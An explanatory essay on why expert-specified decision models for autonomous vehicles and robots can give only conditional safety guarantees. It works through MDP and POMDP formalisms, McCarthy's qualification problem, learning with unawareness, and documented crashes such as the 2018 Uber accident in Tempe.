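# Why safety cannot be guaranteed in every scenario for autonomous systems with expert-specified decision models

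## Decision models written by experts, and what a safety guarantee says about them

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, a delivery robot or a planetary rover, that chooses its own actions to carry out a task people have given it. Many of these machines use a *decision model*: a formal description of the states the machine and its surroundings can be in, the actions available to it, and the effects and costs of those actions. A planning program uses this description to compute what the machine should do. The model is *expert-specified* if engineers or domain experts write it themselves, rather than having a program learn it from data.

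*Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Basich and colleagues, 2022), a paper from a research group at UMass Amherst, argues that however carefully experts specify a decision model, it is infeasible to guarantee safety in every *scenario*, meaning every course of events in the world in which the system has to act. It concludes that a system also needs mechanisms for maintaining safety at *runtime*, while it is operating, in addition to the work its makers did at *design time*, when they wrote and checked the model.

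### The layers of an autonomous system

Self-driving cars usually divide the work of driving among several programs. *A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp et al., 2016) describes a typical arrangement. A perception system uses camera, radar and laser readings to estimate where the car is and what surrounds it. A route planner represents the road network as a weighted graph and looks for the path to the destination with the lowest total weight. Below it, a behavioural layer picks a manoeuvre, such as following the lane, changing lanes or turning right. At a stop line, this layer makes the car stop, tracks other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and lets the car go when its turn comes. A motion planner then converts the manoeuvre into a path that the car can physically follow without hitting any detected obstacle. A feedback controller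 works the steering, throttle and brakes to follow that path, correcting errors as they arise. Unmanned aircraft often have a similar structure, in which an autopilot handles continuous control and a separate decision-maker above it makes the important choices.

The 2022 claim concerns high-level models that operate at roughly the behavioural layer. Driving manuals prescribe a finite number of behaviours for a finite number of contexts. Most teams in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest for driverless cars in a mock city, encoded these as a finite state machine, a chart of behaviours with rules for switching between them. Because other drivers' intentions are uncertain, designers commonly use the probabilistic models defined below instead.

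Two recent research designs reduce driving to a short list of actions. *Vec-QMDP* (2026), a driving planner, gives the car nine actions, which combine three candidate paths (such as staying in lane or moving to an adjacent one) with a sideways shift of −1, 0 or +1 metre. Every action lasts two seconds, and the planner looks eight seconds ahead. It will never choose a two-metre shift, even when one would be useful, because that action is not on the list. *Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2026) simplifies the other cars on a simulated three-lane road in a similar way. Each car keeps its lane or changes left or right while it accelerates, holds its speed or decelerates, and one average value represents each kind of acceleration. The model therefore treats a driver who brakes hard as decelerating at the average rate.

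Some parts of these models are learned from data rather than written by experts. In *Vec-QMDP*, for example, a trained predictor supplies the predicted paths of other road users. Some systems learn much more. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) contrasts the layered design, which industry has widely adopted, with end-to-end systems that train a single policy to turn sensor readings directly into control commands. The robotaxi company Waymo takes an approach somewhere between the two. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it recommends a few large learned models over many specialised modules, so that data and not "brittle human priors" determine what is relevant, but it keeps a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws.

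### Decision processes in symbols

The basic formalism is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a, s′) is the immediate reward for that step.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that arrive later.

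"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the past matters (say, whether the van ahead has already moved once), the expert has to include that information in the state.

A *policy* π: S → A assigns an action to every state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward, so the solution is optimal for the S, A, T and R that somebody supplied. T tends to be the hardest of these to specify. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), most studies in that field use methods with no explicit transition model because accurate transition dynamics are difficult to obtain.

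An MDP presumes that the system can see which state it is in. The *partially observable* version, or POMDP, drops that presumption by adding a set of observations Ω and a function O for the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it led to. In place of a known state the system carries a *belief state* b, a probability distribution over all of S. After action a and observation ω it computes a new belief:

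b′(s′) = η · O(a, s′, ω) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The update carries the old belief forward through the transition probabilities, weights each resulting state by the probability of the new observation in that state, and uses η to rescale the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the object ahead is either a parked car or a garbage truck on its round, with a belief of 0.5 in each. The autonomous car's sensors detect flashing lights, to which the model assigns probability 0.2 for a parked car and 0.8 for a truck. The products are 0.1 and 0.4, so after rescaling the belief is 0.2 for the parked car and 0.8 for the truck. A POMDP policy maps beliefs to actions, π: B → A, where B is the set of all possible beliefs.

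The belief accounts for uncertainty only among the states listed in S. If the object ahead is a fallen tree and S contains only cars and trucks, the belief still assigns all of its probability to cars and trucks.

For tasks with a definite end, designers often use the *stochastic shortest path* problem, or SSP, a tuple ⟨S, A, T, C, s₀, s_g⟩. Here a cost function C takes the place of the reward, s₀ is the start and s_g the goal. The aim is to reach the goal at the lowest expected total cost, and the optimal cost V satisfies

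V(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [C(s, a, s′) + V(s′)], with V(s_g) = 0.

So the cost of a state is the cost of the best next step plus the expected cost of wherever that step leads. This requires a *proper* policy, one that is certain to reach the goal eventually, and any policy that might never reach the goal must have infinite cost from some state.

### A blocked lane in forty states

The running example comes from *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* (Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, 2019). The car in that paper navigates with an SSP whose states are intersections, actions are road segments and costs are the segments' lengths. The model contains no obstacles. When something blocks the lane, the car suspends the navigation model and runs an exception handler, a small secondary model written for that class of obstacle.

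The secondary model is also an SSP. Its state consists of the vehicle's position (obstructed, passing, passing with caution, collision or unobstructed), whether the left lane is open, whether the right lane is open, and whether the obstacle is blocking. That gives 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 states. The vehicle's actions are Stop, Edge, Go, Pass and PassWithCaution. It starts obstructed, its goal is to be unobstructed, and every step before the goal has a cost of one unit.

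Svegliato and colleagues use the same forty states and five actions for every kind of obstacle and change only the probability that the obstacle will stop blocking the road by the next step. When that probability is low, as for a parked car, the computed policy is to Pass at once. When it is medium, as for a garbage truck that stops and goes, the policy is to PassWithCaution. When it is high, as for an animal wandering in the road, the policy is to Stop and let the animal leave.

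An example with invented numbers shows why. If the obstacle clears with probability p at each step, waiting takes 1/p steps on average. Suppose driving around it takes five steps. At p = 0.02, the car would wait fifty steps on average, so it should pass. At p = 0.5, it would wait two, so it should stop. The better choice changes at p = 0.2. This calculation leaves out the middle case, in which the obstacle may well start moving while the car is still alongside it.

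The vehicle's behaviour thus depends on a figure that an expert had to estimate. Someone in the "parked" car may be about to pull out. If the system treats that car as a static obstacle, it still outputs Pass, with no error in the calculation.

### What a guarantee covers

To guarantee that a policy is safe, one marks some states as unsafe, such as the collision states among the forty, and proves that every course of events the model allows under that policy avoids them. Write M for the set of courses of events that the model allows, W for the set that the world can actually produce, and U for those that pass through an unsafe state. The proof shows that M and U have no member in common. Passengers care whether W and U have a member in common, and the proof rules this out only if W ⊆ M, that is, only if the model allows every course of events that the world can produce. The proof is therefore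 a *conditional guarantee*, a proof of safety that holds if the world behaves as the model and its assumptions state. An *unanticipated scenario* is a course of events for which this condition fails, because the model leaves it out or represents it wrongly in a way that matters for safety.

No proof inside the model can establish the condition, since the condition is a statement about the world. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* notes that nobody is going to formally verify that Newtonian mechanics is correct, only that if it is correct, the car will not crash in some situation. The premises are often more ordinary than Newton's laws. The simplest useful model of a car's motion, as Paden and colleagues present it, has two wheels on a rigid link and assumes that the wheels do not slip. A collision-avoidance proof built on this model is still valid when the road is icy, but the car may slide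 into the junction anyway.

The guarantee for the blocked lane is also conditional. The model treats collision and endless waiting as dead ends, which are states that the vehicle never leaves and that cost one unit per step forever. Any modelled chance of collision therefore makes a policy's expected cost infinite, so a policy with finite expected cost has no such chance. Svegliato and colleagues argue that a finite-cost policy exists because the vehicle can always Stop, stay out of the dead ends, and reach its goal once the obstacle no longer blocks the lane. This argument requires the obstacle to move eventually, but the paper defines a static obstacle as one that stays put permanently. Stopping for a static obstacle leads to the endless wait, so the vehicle needs an open lane, and the proof does not show that there is one. The theorem also does not cover a pedestrian who steps out from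 behind the garbage truck, because none of the model's forty states includes one.

The same structure appears outside driving. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, calls a state *live* if the system can still reach its goal from there, with human help if needed. The Curiosity rover on Mars has a safe mode meant to preserve such a state. After certain irregularities, it waits for engineers on Earth to work out a new plan. Its battery must stay charged in the meantime, because a rover with a flat battery and no way to recharge it has reached a dead end. Zilberstein calls a system strong if it always maintains a safe state, but adds that this ability is relative to a given model of human behaviour, such as one in which humans always respond eventually.

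Some designers now state the condition explicitly. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), where a general-purpose AI model does the planning, safety depends on one numbered assumption and on no property of the planner. Better physical evidence, for example from multi-viewpoint checks or independent hardware interlocks, would strengthen the guarantee, but a better planner would not. *Safe-ROS* (2025) is an architecture in which a formally verified component monitors a robot and intervenes. Its guarantees are similarly limited, applying mainly to that component's internal decisions and not to the whole robot in the real world.

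### Safe in the model, safe in every scenario, safe enough

A proof can settle whether a policy is *safe in the model*. *Safe in every scenario* is a much stronger property because it also requires the model to cover whatever happens in the world. Svegliato and colleagues consider this stronger property infeasible to guarantee, but their claim does not affect the validity of proofs about models.

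Engineers can get closer to the stronger property by limiting the system to an *operational design domain*, the set of stated conditions (roads, weather, speeds, times of day) in which it is meant to operate. If a car copes badly with heavy rain or poorly marked roads, its makers can exclude both, but they then depend on the car or its operator to notice when the rain starts. A guarantee also has to cover events that can happen within the stated conditions, such as a child running into a dry, well-marked street at noon.

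*Safe enough* is a judgement about risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Regulators use this notion. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which require manufacturers to show evidence that a system "poses no unreasonable risk", according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The rules limit this standard to the operational design domain and to deaths that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the supplier AUTOCRYPT. A vehicle could meet the standard and still encounter scenarios that nobody foresaw.

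A low total of deaths may not be enough either. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical in which autonomous cars replace all human drivers in the United States overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. All 10,000 are children in marked school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. The drop in total deaths would be an enormous improvement, but it is hard to imagine the public accepting this outcome.

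## The case that the gaps cannot be closed at design time

In its 2022 paper, the UMass group treats it as infeasible to keep adding to a model until it allows everything the world can produce, as a proof of safety would require. The group had given its reasons in its 2019 paper on the blocked lane. There, Svegliato and colleagues wrote that a model lacks the information to resolve a scenario it does not capture, that naively extending it to capture more scenarios makes it exponentially larger, and that some scenarios will always remain outside it.

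The last of these reasons is nearly true by the definition of an unanticipated scenario. What needs an argument is that after experts have added a thousand scenarios, there is still another that matters for safety. The UMass papers, together with older work in logic and decision theory, supply an argument with four premises:

1. Every kind of exception that experts add to a model multiplies its size, so they cannot add many.
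2. Nobody can list all the conditions an action needs in order to have its modelled effect.
3. When something outside the model happens, the model contains no information about how to deal with it, and probabilities over the listed possibilities do not supply any.
4. The costs in a model leave out some of the harm that the system's actions can do, even when everything else goes as modelled.

The conclusion is that experts cannot know that a decision model they write for an open environment, such as a public street, covers everything that matters for safety. The premise about size is the easiest to quantify, but it is also the weakest.

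### The size of a merged model

The car in the 2019 paper uses separate models for its map and its obstacle problems. If an expert merged them into one model, used to plan the route and handle every obstacle along it, each state would consist of an intersection and, for each type of obstacle, one of the forty situations described earlier. With 30 intersections and n types of obstacle, the merged model would have 30 × 40ⁿ states.

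| Types of obstacle | States in the merged model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 48,000 |
| 3 | 1,920,000 |
| 4 | 76,800,000 |
| 5 | 3,072,000,000 |

Each further type of obstacle multiplies the number of states by forty. A dozen types, which is not many for a city street, would give about 5 × 10²⁰ states. The car also cannot identify the type of an obstacle with certainty, so the merged model is a POMDP. With three types, a single belief is a list of 1.92 million probabilities, and the policy must cover every possible list. Svegliato and colleagues call this problem intractable even for state-of-the-art solvers, although the solver they cite dates from 2003.

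Much of the growth comes from the merging method. The forty situations for a parked car and the forty for a garbage truck both include the vehicle's position and the condition of the lanes on either side, even though there is only one vehicle, with one lane on its left and one on its right. If the expert stores those facts once and records separately whether each type of obstacle is blocking, the number of states falls to 30 × 20 × 2ⁿ, which is 4,800 for three types. If the car also never meets more than one obstacle at a time, the model needs only those shared facts, the obstacle's type and whether it is blocking. That gives 30 × 20 × 2n states, or 3,600 for three types, and the growth is no longer exponential.

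The assumption that exceptions occur one at a time leaves another gap, because it excludes cases such as an animal running out from behind a garbage truck. Svegliato and colleagues leave exceptions that occur together and interact to future work.

Planning methods have improved as well. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) describes a learner that exploits a problem's structure and reaches optimal policies in problems with around a million states, though these are MDPs, which are easier than partially observable problems. Another UMass paper, *Solving Markov Decision Processes with Partial State Abstractions* (2021), describes a planner that groups states whose differences seem irrelevant and finds near-optimal solutions to large problems in minutes, where other methods take hours. According to its abstract, however, such planners can discard details needed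 for effective behaviour.

Model size affects safety mainly because someone has to judge which details can be left out to make the model small enough to solve, and a wrong judgement leaves a gap. But if size were the only difficulty, more computing power and better solvers would eventually remove it.

### Conditions that nobody can finish listing

A faster computer would not solve what the computer scientist John McCarthy called the *qualification problem*. In 1960 McCarthy proposed a program with common sense, which would store its knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce from them what to do. The problem arises in writing those sentences, because a rule can depend on too many conditions to list. *Circumscription*, McCarthy's 1980 paper, gives the example of the rule that one can cross a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right fit for each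 other. One can keep adding such conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone will still be able to think of another.

In the section *Missionaries and Cannibals* of the same paper, McCarthy illustrates this with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The standard model uses three digits to count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. Getting from 331 to 000 takes eleven crossings, and the digits allow only 32 combinations, fewer than the blocked lane has.

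McCarthy then imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor excludes one. If the bridge is ruled out, the person proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. The same person objects to the official solution because the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Each change to the wording removes one objection but leaves room for others. McCarthy suspects that the only wording without gaps would amount to spelling out the three-digit model in English. Whoever writes a puzzle can do that because they decide what exists in it, but nobody can decide what exists at a real river.

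*Circumscription* is McCarthy's formal account of how people get across anyway. Let A be the known facts and P(x) the statement that x prevents the action. Circumscribing P in A gives the rule

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x)).

Here Φ is any candidate list of things that prevent the action. If the list meets every requirement that the facts place on P, and everything on it does prevent the action, then nothing else does, so the only obstacles are those the facts require.

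In the car example, suppose the action Pass succeeds unless something prevents it, and the only obstacle listed in the facts is a closed lane. Circumscription then lets us conclude that the car can pass whenever a lane is open. If we add the fact that a cable hangs across the open lane, the conclusion no longer follows. In ordinary logic, by contrast, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. McCarthy therefore treats the results of circumscription as conjectures that the facts at hand include all the relevant ones.

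Experts who write down the states and transition probabilities of a decision model make the same conjecture, usually without stating it. This conjecture is another form of the condition W ⊆ M.

Unlike pure logic, probabilistic planning can account for an action's failures without naming every cause. The model can give Pass a 1% chance of failure and leave the causes unspecified. This works tolerably well when the failure rate is steady and failure leads to a state in the model, but badly when the unnamed cause varies. In an invented example, passing fails 0.1% of the time on dry days and 20% of the time on icy ones, and one day in twenty is icy, so the average failure rate is about 1.1%. On an icy day, a planner using that average will accept about 18 times the risk in its model, and it cannot choose differently because the model has no "icy" state.

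A safety guarantee needs to cover only the conditions whose failure hurts someone, but there is no evident reason to think that even this shorter list ends. Most unlisted conditions may be harmless. If the oars are missing, for example, the travellers stay dry on the bank. But whether a condition belongs on the list depends on the circumstances, since a leak that is only a nuisance at the jetty is dangerous in midstream.

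People still cross rivers sensibly despite all this. McCarthy notes that a program could carry out its plan at once or first look for further facts that might require changing it. Looking for those facts means inspecting the actual boat at the riverside, after the rules have been written.

### Probabilities over an incomplete list

A POMDP is designed to handle uncertainty, but its belief update conceals how badly the listed states can fit an observation. In the fallen tree example, suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.5 each for a parked car and a garbage truck. The sensors then report a shape that the model gives a probability of 0.001 if the object is a car and 0.002 if it is a truck. The products are 0.0005 and 0.001, which rescale to a belief of one third car and two thirds truck. Neither state explains the shape well, yet the final belief looks like ordinary mild uncertainty.

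The only sign of trouble is the rescaling factor η, which is about 667 here, compared with 2 in the earlier example with the flashing lights. An engineer can set an alarm on η. The alarm may indicate that something is missing from the list, but not what it is or how to get past it.

McCarthy had already answered the suggestion that probabilities would solve the problem because a bridge is unlikely. He replied that people form a normal picture of the situation before they consider bridges or sea monsters at all. One must include a bridge among the possibilities before giving it a low probability.

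Adding a catch-all state called "something else" helps only a little, because the model then needs transition probabilities for that state, and nobody can say what usually happens when a car drives past an unspecified object. Svegliato and colleagues use a handler that passes unrecognised obstacles to the driver, and they assume that this handler can resolve anything. Their robustness theorem covers only obstacles that the car can detect and identify, so safety in all other cases depends on the person who takes over.

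A more ambitious hope is that a system could fill in the list itself if it knew the list might be incomplete. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) shows when that is possible. The decision maker starts with only some of the actions in an MDP, but knows that others may exist. It has an *explore* action, which leaves the state unchanged and sometimes reveals a new action. The function D(j, t) gives the probability that the t-th exploration in a state succeeds, when j actions remain to be found and every earlier exploration there has failed.

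If one action is missing, the probability that t explorations all fail is

(1 − D(1,1)) × (1 − D(1,2)) × … × (1 − D(1,t)).

This product shrinks to zero exactly when the sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) + … grows without limit, provided no single exploration is certain to succeed. If the sum does grow without limit, a decision maker can learn to play near-optimally, meaning that with high probability its average reward comes within any chosen margin of the benchmark set by the best policies. The algorithm that achieves this does not require the number of states or actions as input. If the sum is finite, in general no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play, however long it runs.

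If D(1,t) = 1/(t+1), the chance of having found nothing after t attempts is 1/(t+1), so discovery is 99% likely after 99 attempts and 99.9% likely after 999. If instead D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)², the example Halpern and colleagues use, the chance of having found nothing is (t+2)/(2(t+1)). It is 75% after one attempt and about 55% after ten, and it stays above 50% however many attempts are made. The decision maker in that example knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward it brings, but this knowledge does not improve the odds of finding it.

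Learning takes polynomial time when the sum of the D(1,t) terms grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, but exponential time when it grows only like the logarithm of that logarithm. In the exponential case, Halpern and colleagues advise that human engineers design the actions.

Halpern and colleagues' theorem concerns missing actions, but the same product of failure probabilities describes any search for a missing item, including a design team's search for hazards. If the team is checking a finite set of possibilities, it may eventually find them all. Halpern and colleagues give the example of learning to fly a helicopter, where a designer can divide the space of controls into a finite grid and try points at random. The chance of success per attempt is then constant, and the sum diverges. When people try to list what might happen on a street, they think of the obvious hazards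 in early meetings and fewer new ones in later meetings. Nobody can measure how quickly the chance of finding the next hazard is falling, because that would require knowing about hazards that nobody has thought of. The formal model takes D as given, as the decision maker's own subjective estimate. The theorem therefore proves that unlimited effort may fail to complete a list, but not that every list of street hazards must stay incomplete.

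Halpern and colleagues also write that being unaware of some states causes no major problems, which seems to count against the whole argument. On a road, the missing item is usually a state, such as the fallen tree, and the action that would deal with it may well already be on the list of actions.

The remark holds for the kind of learning they study. They build on R-MAX, an earlier algorithm that adds new states as it encounters them and learns what each action does there by trying it many times. Until it has done so, it assigns the action the maximum reward, which leads it to try the action. This is acceptable in a video game, but a car that learned this way would drive at unfamiliar objects to learn the effect.

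The mathematical guarantee does not protect against this either. Halpern and colleagues score a policy by its long-run average reward from the worst possible starting state. In the blocked-lane model, the collision state is a dead end. If its reward is zero, the lowest in the model, then every policy scores zero from there and the benchmark for near-optimal play is also zero, so even a policy that drives straight into the truck meets the benchmark. Missing states are a minor problem only where a learner can recover from its mistakes.

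Later work shows that, in practice, the missing information comes either from the machine's own experiments or from a person who already has it. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, applied the framework to a humanoid robot that learns to walk on its own by finding the few useful movements among an enormous number of possible ones. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* replaces random discovery with advice from an expert, who can reveal a factor that the learner had not considered.

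### Harm that the cost function omits

Even if a car meets only obstacles on its list, predicts all of them correctly and reaches its destination, it can still do damage. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2022) define *negative side effects* as undesirable effects of an agent's actions that its model does not represent. They regard incomplete models as inevitable in open environments because of the practical limits on specifying a model precisely and collecting data for it. In a companion article, they apply this to both handcrafted and machine-acquired models.

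The blocked-lane model penalises only steps. Suppose the quickest way round the garbage truck takes the car close enough to a cyclist to force the cyclist onto the kerb. The model includes no cyclist and no penalty for frightening one, so the manoeuvre is optimal under the model. No exception handler starts, because nothing is blocking the car. An alarm for unexpected observations would not go off either if the sensor readings matched the model's predictions.

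Saisubramanian and her co-authors propose a remedy that works after deployment. The agent learns a penalty for the side effect, from human feedback or from its own exploration. It then looks for the policy with the smallest penalty that gives up no more than a fixed amount of performance on its task, called the *slack*. If a car's best route around an obstacle takes five steps and the slack is two, the car may choose any policy with an expected length of up to seven steps. With a slack of zero, it can avoid the side effect only if doing so takes no extra time.

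This ordering puts the task ahead of avoiding side effects, which is reasonable when the side effect is splashing a pedestrian but wrong when it is injuring one. Potential users seem to make a similar distinction. For a 2021 paper, Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein surveyed 183 people about a robot vacuum cleaner and a self-driving car. Respondents would tolerate side effects that were not safety-critical, but wanted as few of them as possible.

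This premise is narrower evidence about accidents than the premises about missing conditions and missing information, because many side effects are only annoyances. It does show that a perfect list of states and perfect transition probabilities would still not be enough to guarantee safety, because somebody also has to write down everything that counts as harm.

### Infeasible in open environments

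An expert could write a complete model by luck, so these premises do not prove that one is impossible. But in an open environment, experts have no way to establish that they have succeeded. "Infeasible", the word in the 2022 paper, is therefore as strong a claim as these premises support. Another UMass paper, *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (2021), is more cautious, describing accounting for every unique situation that a deployed robot could face as "often an infeasible task".

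Driverless metros are a clear case where the gaps can be closed at design time. They have carried passengers for decades on track that other traffic cannot enter. The builders put the line in a tunnel, on a viaduct or behind fences, and many lines also have platform doors that keep people off the rails. Because the track is closed off and the train cannot steer, a model of its movements needs little more than its position and speed, whether the track ahead is free, and whether the doors are closed.

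The argument is much weaker in this setting. There are few kinds of exception, so the model stays small. Walls and doors enforce conditions that designers of street vehicles cannot guarantee. The remaining possibilities are close to what Halpern and colleagues call "finite and understood", so engineers can search them systematically. Railway builders shrink W, the set of events that the world can produce, until it fits inside M, the set that the model allows, whereas designers of street vehicles try to enlarge M until it includes W.

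The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes high-reliability engineering in general as starting the same way, with engineers who understand exactly which situations the product has to work in, including temperatures, vibrations and people trying to break it. A segregated railway comes about as close to this as any transport system. Its guarantee is still conditional, because a fence can fail and a tunnel can flood. But an inspector can check a fence, while a guarantee for a street would rest on the assumption that nothing new will happen there, which nobody can inspect.

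An environment can be closed off to different degrees. Saisubramanian and her co-authors describe a modest form, in which a person rearranges the surroundings so that a robot does less damage while it works. An operational design domain is another partial form.

Space exploration is an extreme case. NASA JPL's *Risk-Aware Machine Learning for Resilient Space Exploration* describes the traditional approach to spacecraft autonomy as a design that works robustly in all expected situations. JPL predicts that this approach will fail on more remote worlds because too much about them is uncertain. JPL made the prediction while describing a project to develop an alternative, so it had a reason to put it strongly. Still, nobody can control the environment in advance at a landing site that no machine has visited.

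Design-time work is still useful because it lets a team treat each hazard it finds before anyone gets hurt. By this argument, though, the team cannot know when it has found the last one. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that autonomy does not undermine existing safety processes, but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

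### Cautious models and unlisted cases

A good objection to the argument about lists is that a model can cover a thing without naming it. Suppose the experts drop the distinction between parked cars, garbage trucks and animals, and write instead that any object may move in any direction at any speed up to some limit. That single inequality covers infinitely many scenarios that nobody mentioned, including the fallen tree, which does not move, and a runaway shopping trolley. Designers can base proofs on such models, and the qualification problem does not affect those proofs as long as the inequality holds.

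The objection is correct, and it refutes any version of the argument that relies only on there being too many scenarios to write down. But a more cautious model makes the car drive more slowly. The pedestrian hidden behind the garbage truck is an example, with invented but plausible numbers. The car passes with one metre of clearance, needs 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The model allows a hidden person to step out at up to 2 metres per second, so someone could reach the car's path in half a second. The car must stop by then, which leaves 0.3 seconds for braking and limits its speed to 1.8 metres per second, or about 6.5 kilometres an hour. If the experts raise the pedestrian's assumed top speed to 4 metres per second to allow for a running child, the car's limit falls to about 1 kilometre an hour.

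The car would have to drive this slowly past every parked van, since a child might be behind any of them. Not driving at all would keep it from hitting anyone, but experts will be under pressure to relax the bound until the car is useful, and each relaxation again leaves some possible events outside the model.

Caution also works only for hazards that the model can represent. The calculation above uses positions, speeds and braking. On ice, where the brakes might slow the car at 1 metre per second squared, the same car at the same 1.8 metres per second needs 1.8 seconds of braking to stop. An expert who thinks of ice can lower the braking figure and accept that the car will drive more slowly. But a live power cable lying flat on the road does not move and takes up almost no space, so no worst-case assumption about moving objects will keep the car off it.

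## What the missing scenarios look like in operation

Accident reports and recall filings show which gaps in decision models have caused trouble. The table below groups unanticipated scenarios by the part of the model that fails.

| What fails in the model | Documented case |
|---|---|
| Other road users break an assumption about their behaviour | Uber test car in Tempe, 2018; two robot cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, 2007 |
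| The state leaves out a variable | Probably a Waymo car and a hidden police officer, 2026 |
| Exceptions that the system handles one at a time occur together | Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut, 2025 |
| An action has an effect that the model omits | No clear case for a single vehicle; the power cut is one for a fleet |
| Written rules conflict | Waymo cars and school buses, 2025 |
| The objective omits a harm | No clear case on the road; a simulated naval ship |
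| The system leaves its operational design domain unnoticed | No clear case; Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes, 2026, come nearest |

A case directly supports the argument about incomplete models only if the model was missing something. If the model covered the situation but a sensor misread it, or a person gave the system a wrong answer, better sensors or better staff might have prevented the harm. Most real incidents involve both kinds of failure. Nearly all the recent cases involve Waymo, whose cars rely heavily on learned models, so they are only partial tests of expert-written models.

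### Road users who do not behave as assumed

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the crash partly to how the car's software predicted movement. The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", then predicted its path from the typical goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. It could assign a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk or to "other" objects, which it treated as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions.

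The car's records show what followed from these rules.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
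| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Avoiding her would now have taken harder braking than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the human operator could take over. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

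The car had enough time to stop. It was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and a car at 45 mph needs only about 42 metres to stop, even within the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake.

The NTSB states that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians, which is a gap in the model. The unstable classification of the victim is a perception failure. Neither fully explains the crash. If the software had classified her as a pedestrian throughout, it might have predicted the crossing from her speed, even without assigning her a goal. If it had kept her earlier positions, they would have shown something moving steadily across the road, whatever its class. The rule that discarded those positions turned classification errors into prediction errors. That rule is also part of the model, because it determined what information a prediction could use.

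The case is weaker evidence for the claim that experts could not have closed the gap. The NTSB found that Uber had failed to manage an "anticipated" safety risk, which included the system's inability to predict the path of someone crossing midblock. Signs on the median beside the crash site told pedestrians not to cross there, and Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

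Uber's repairs addressed more than jaywalking. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes, which helps with any object that is hard to classify, including kinds nobody has listed. It also brakes without the one-second delay, even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. It classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was the company's own test, on a crash its engineers had already studied, and the software also contained other changes.

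A much milder accident, in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, involved a similar assumption. MIT's robot car Talos and Cornell's Skynet collided at low speed while both were entering a main road. The two teams investigated together, and *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) presents their findings.

Talos predicted paths only for obstacles it classed as moving. A stationary object can appear to move when the car observing it moves, so the MIT team counted an obstacle as moving only above 3 metres per second. Skynet had stopped, reversed and stopped again at the junction. Talos pulled out to pass it on the left, then turned right, across its front, to line up with the exit lane. By then Skynet was moving forward at 1.5 metres per second. Because this was below the threshold, Talos's planner treated Skynet as a cluster of static objects, and it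 detected that its path was blocked only 0.55 seconds before contact. Skynet's planner had ignored Talos because Talos was outside the polygon that represented Skynet's lane.

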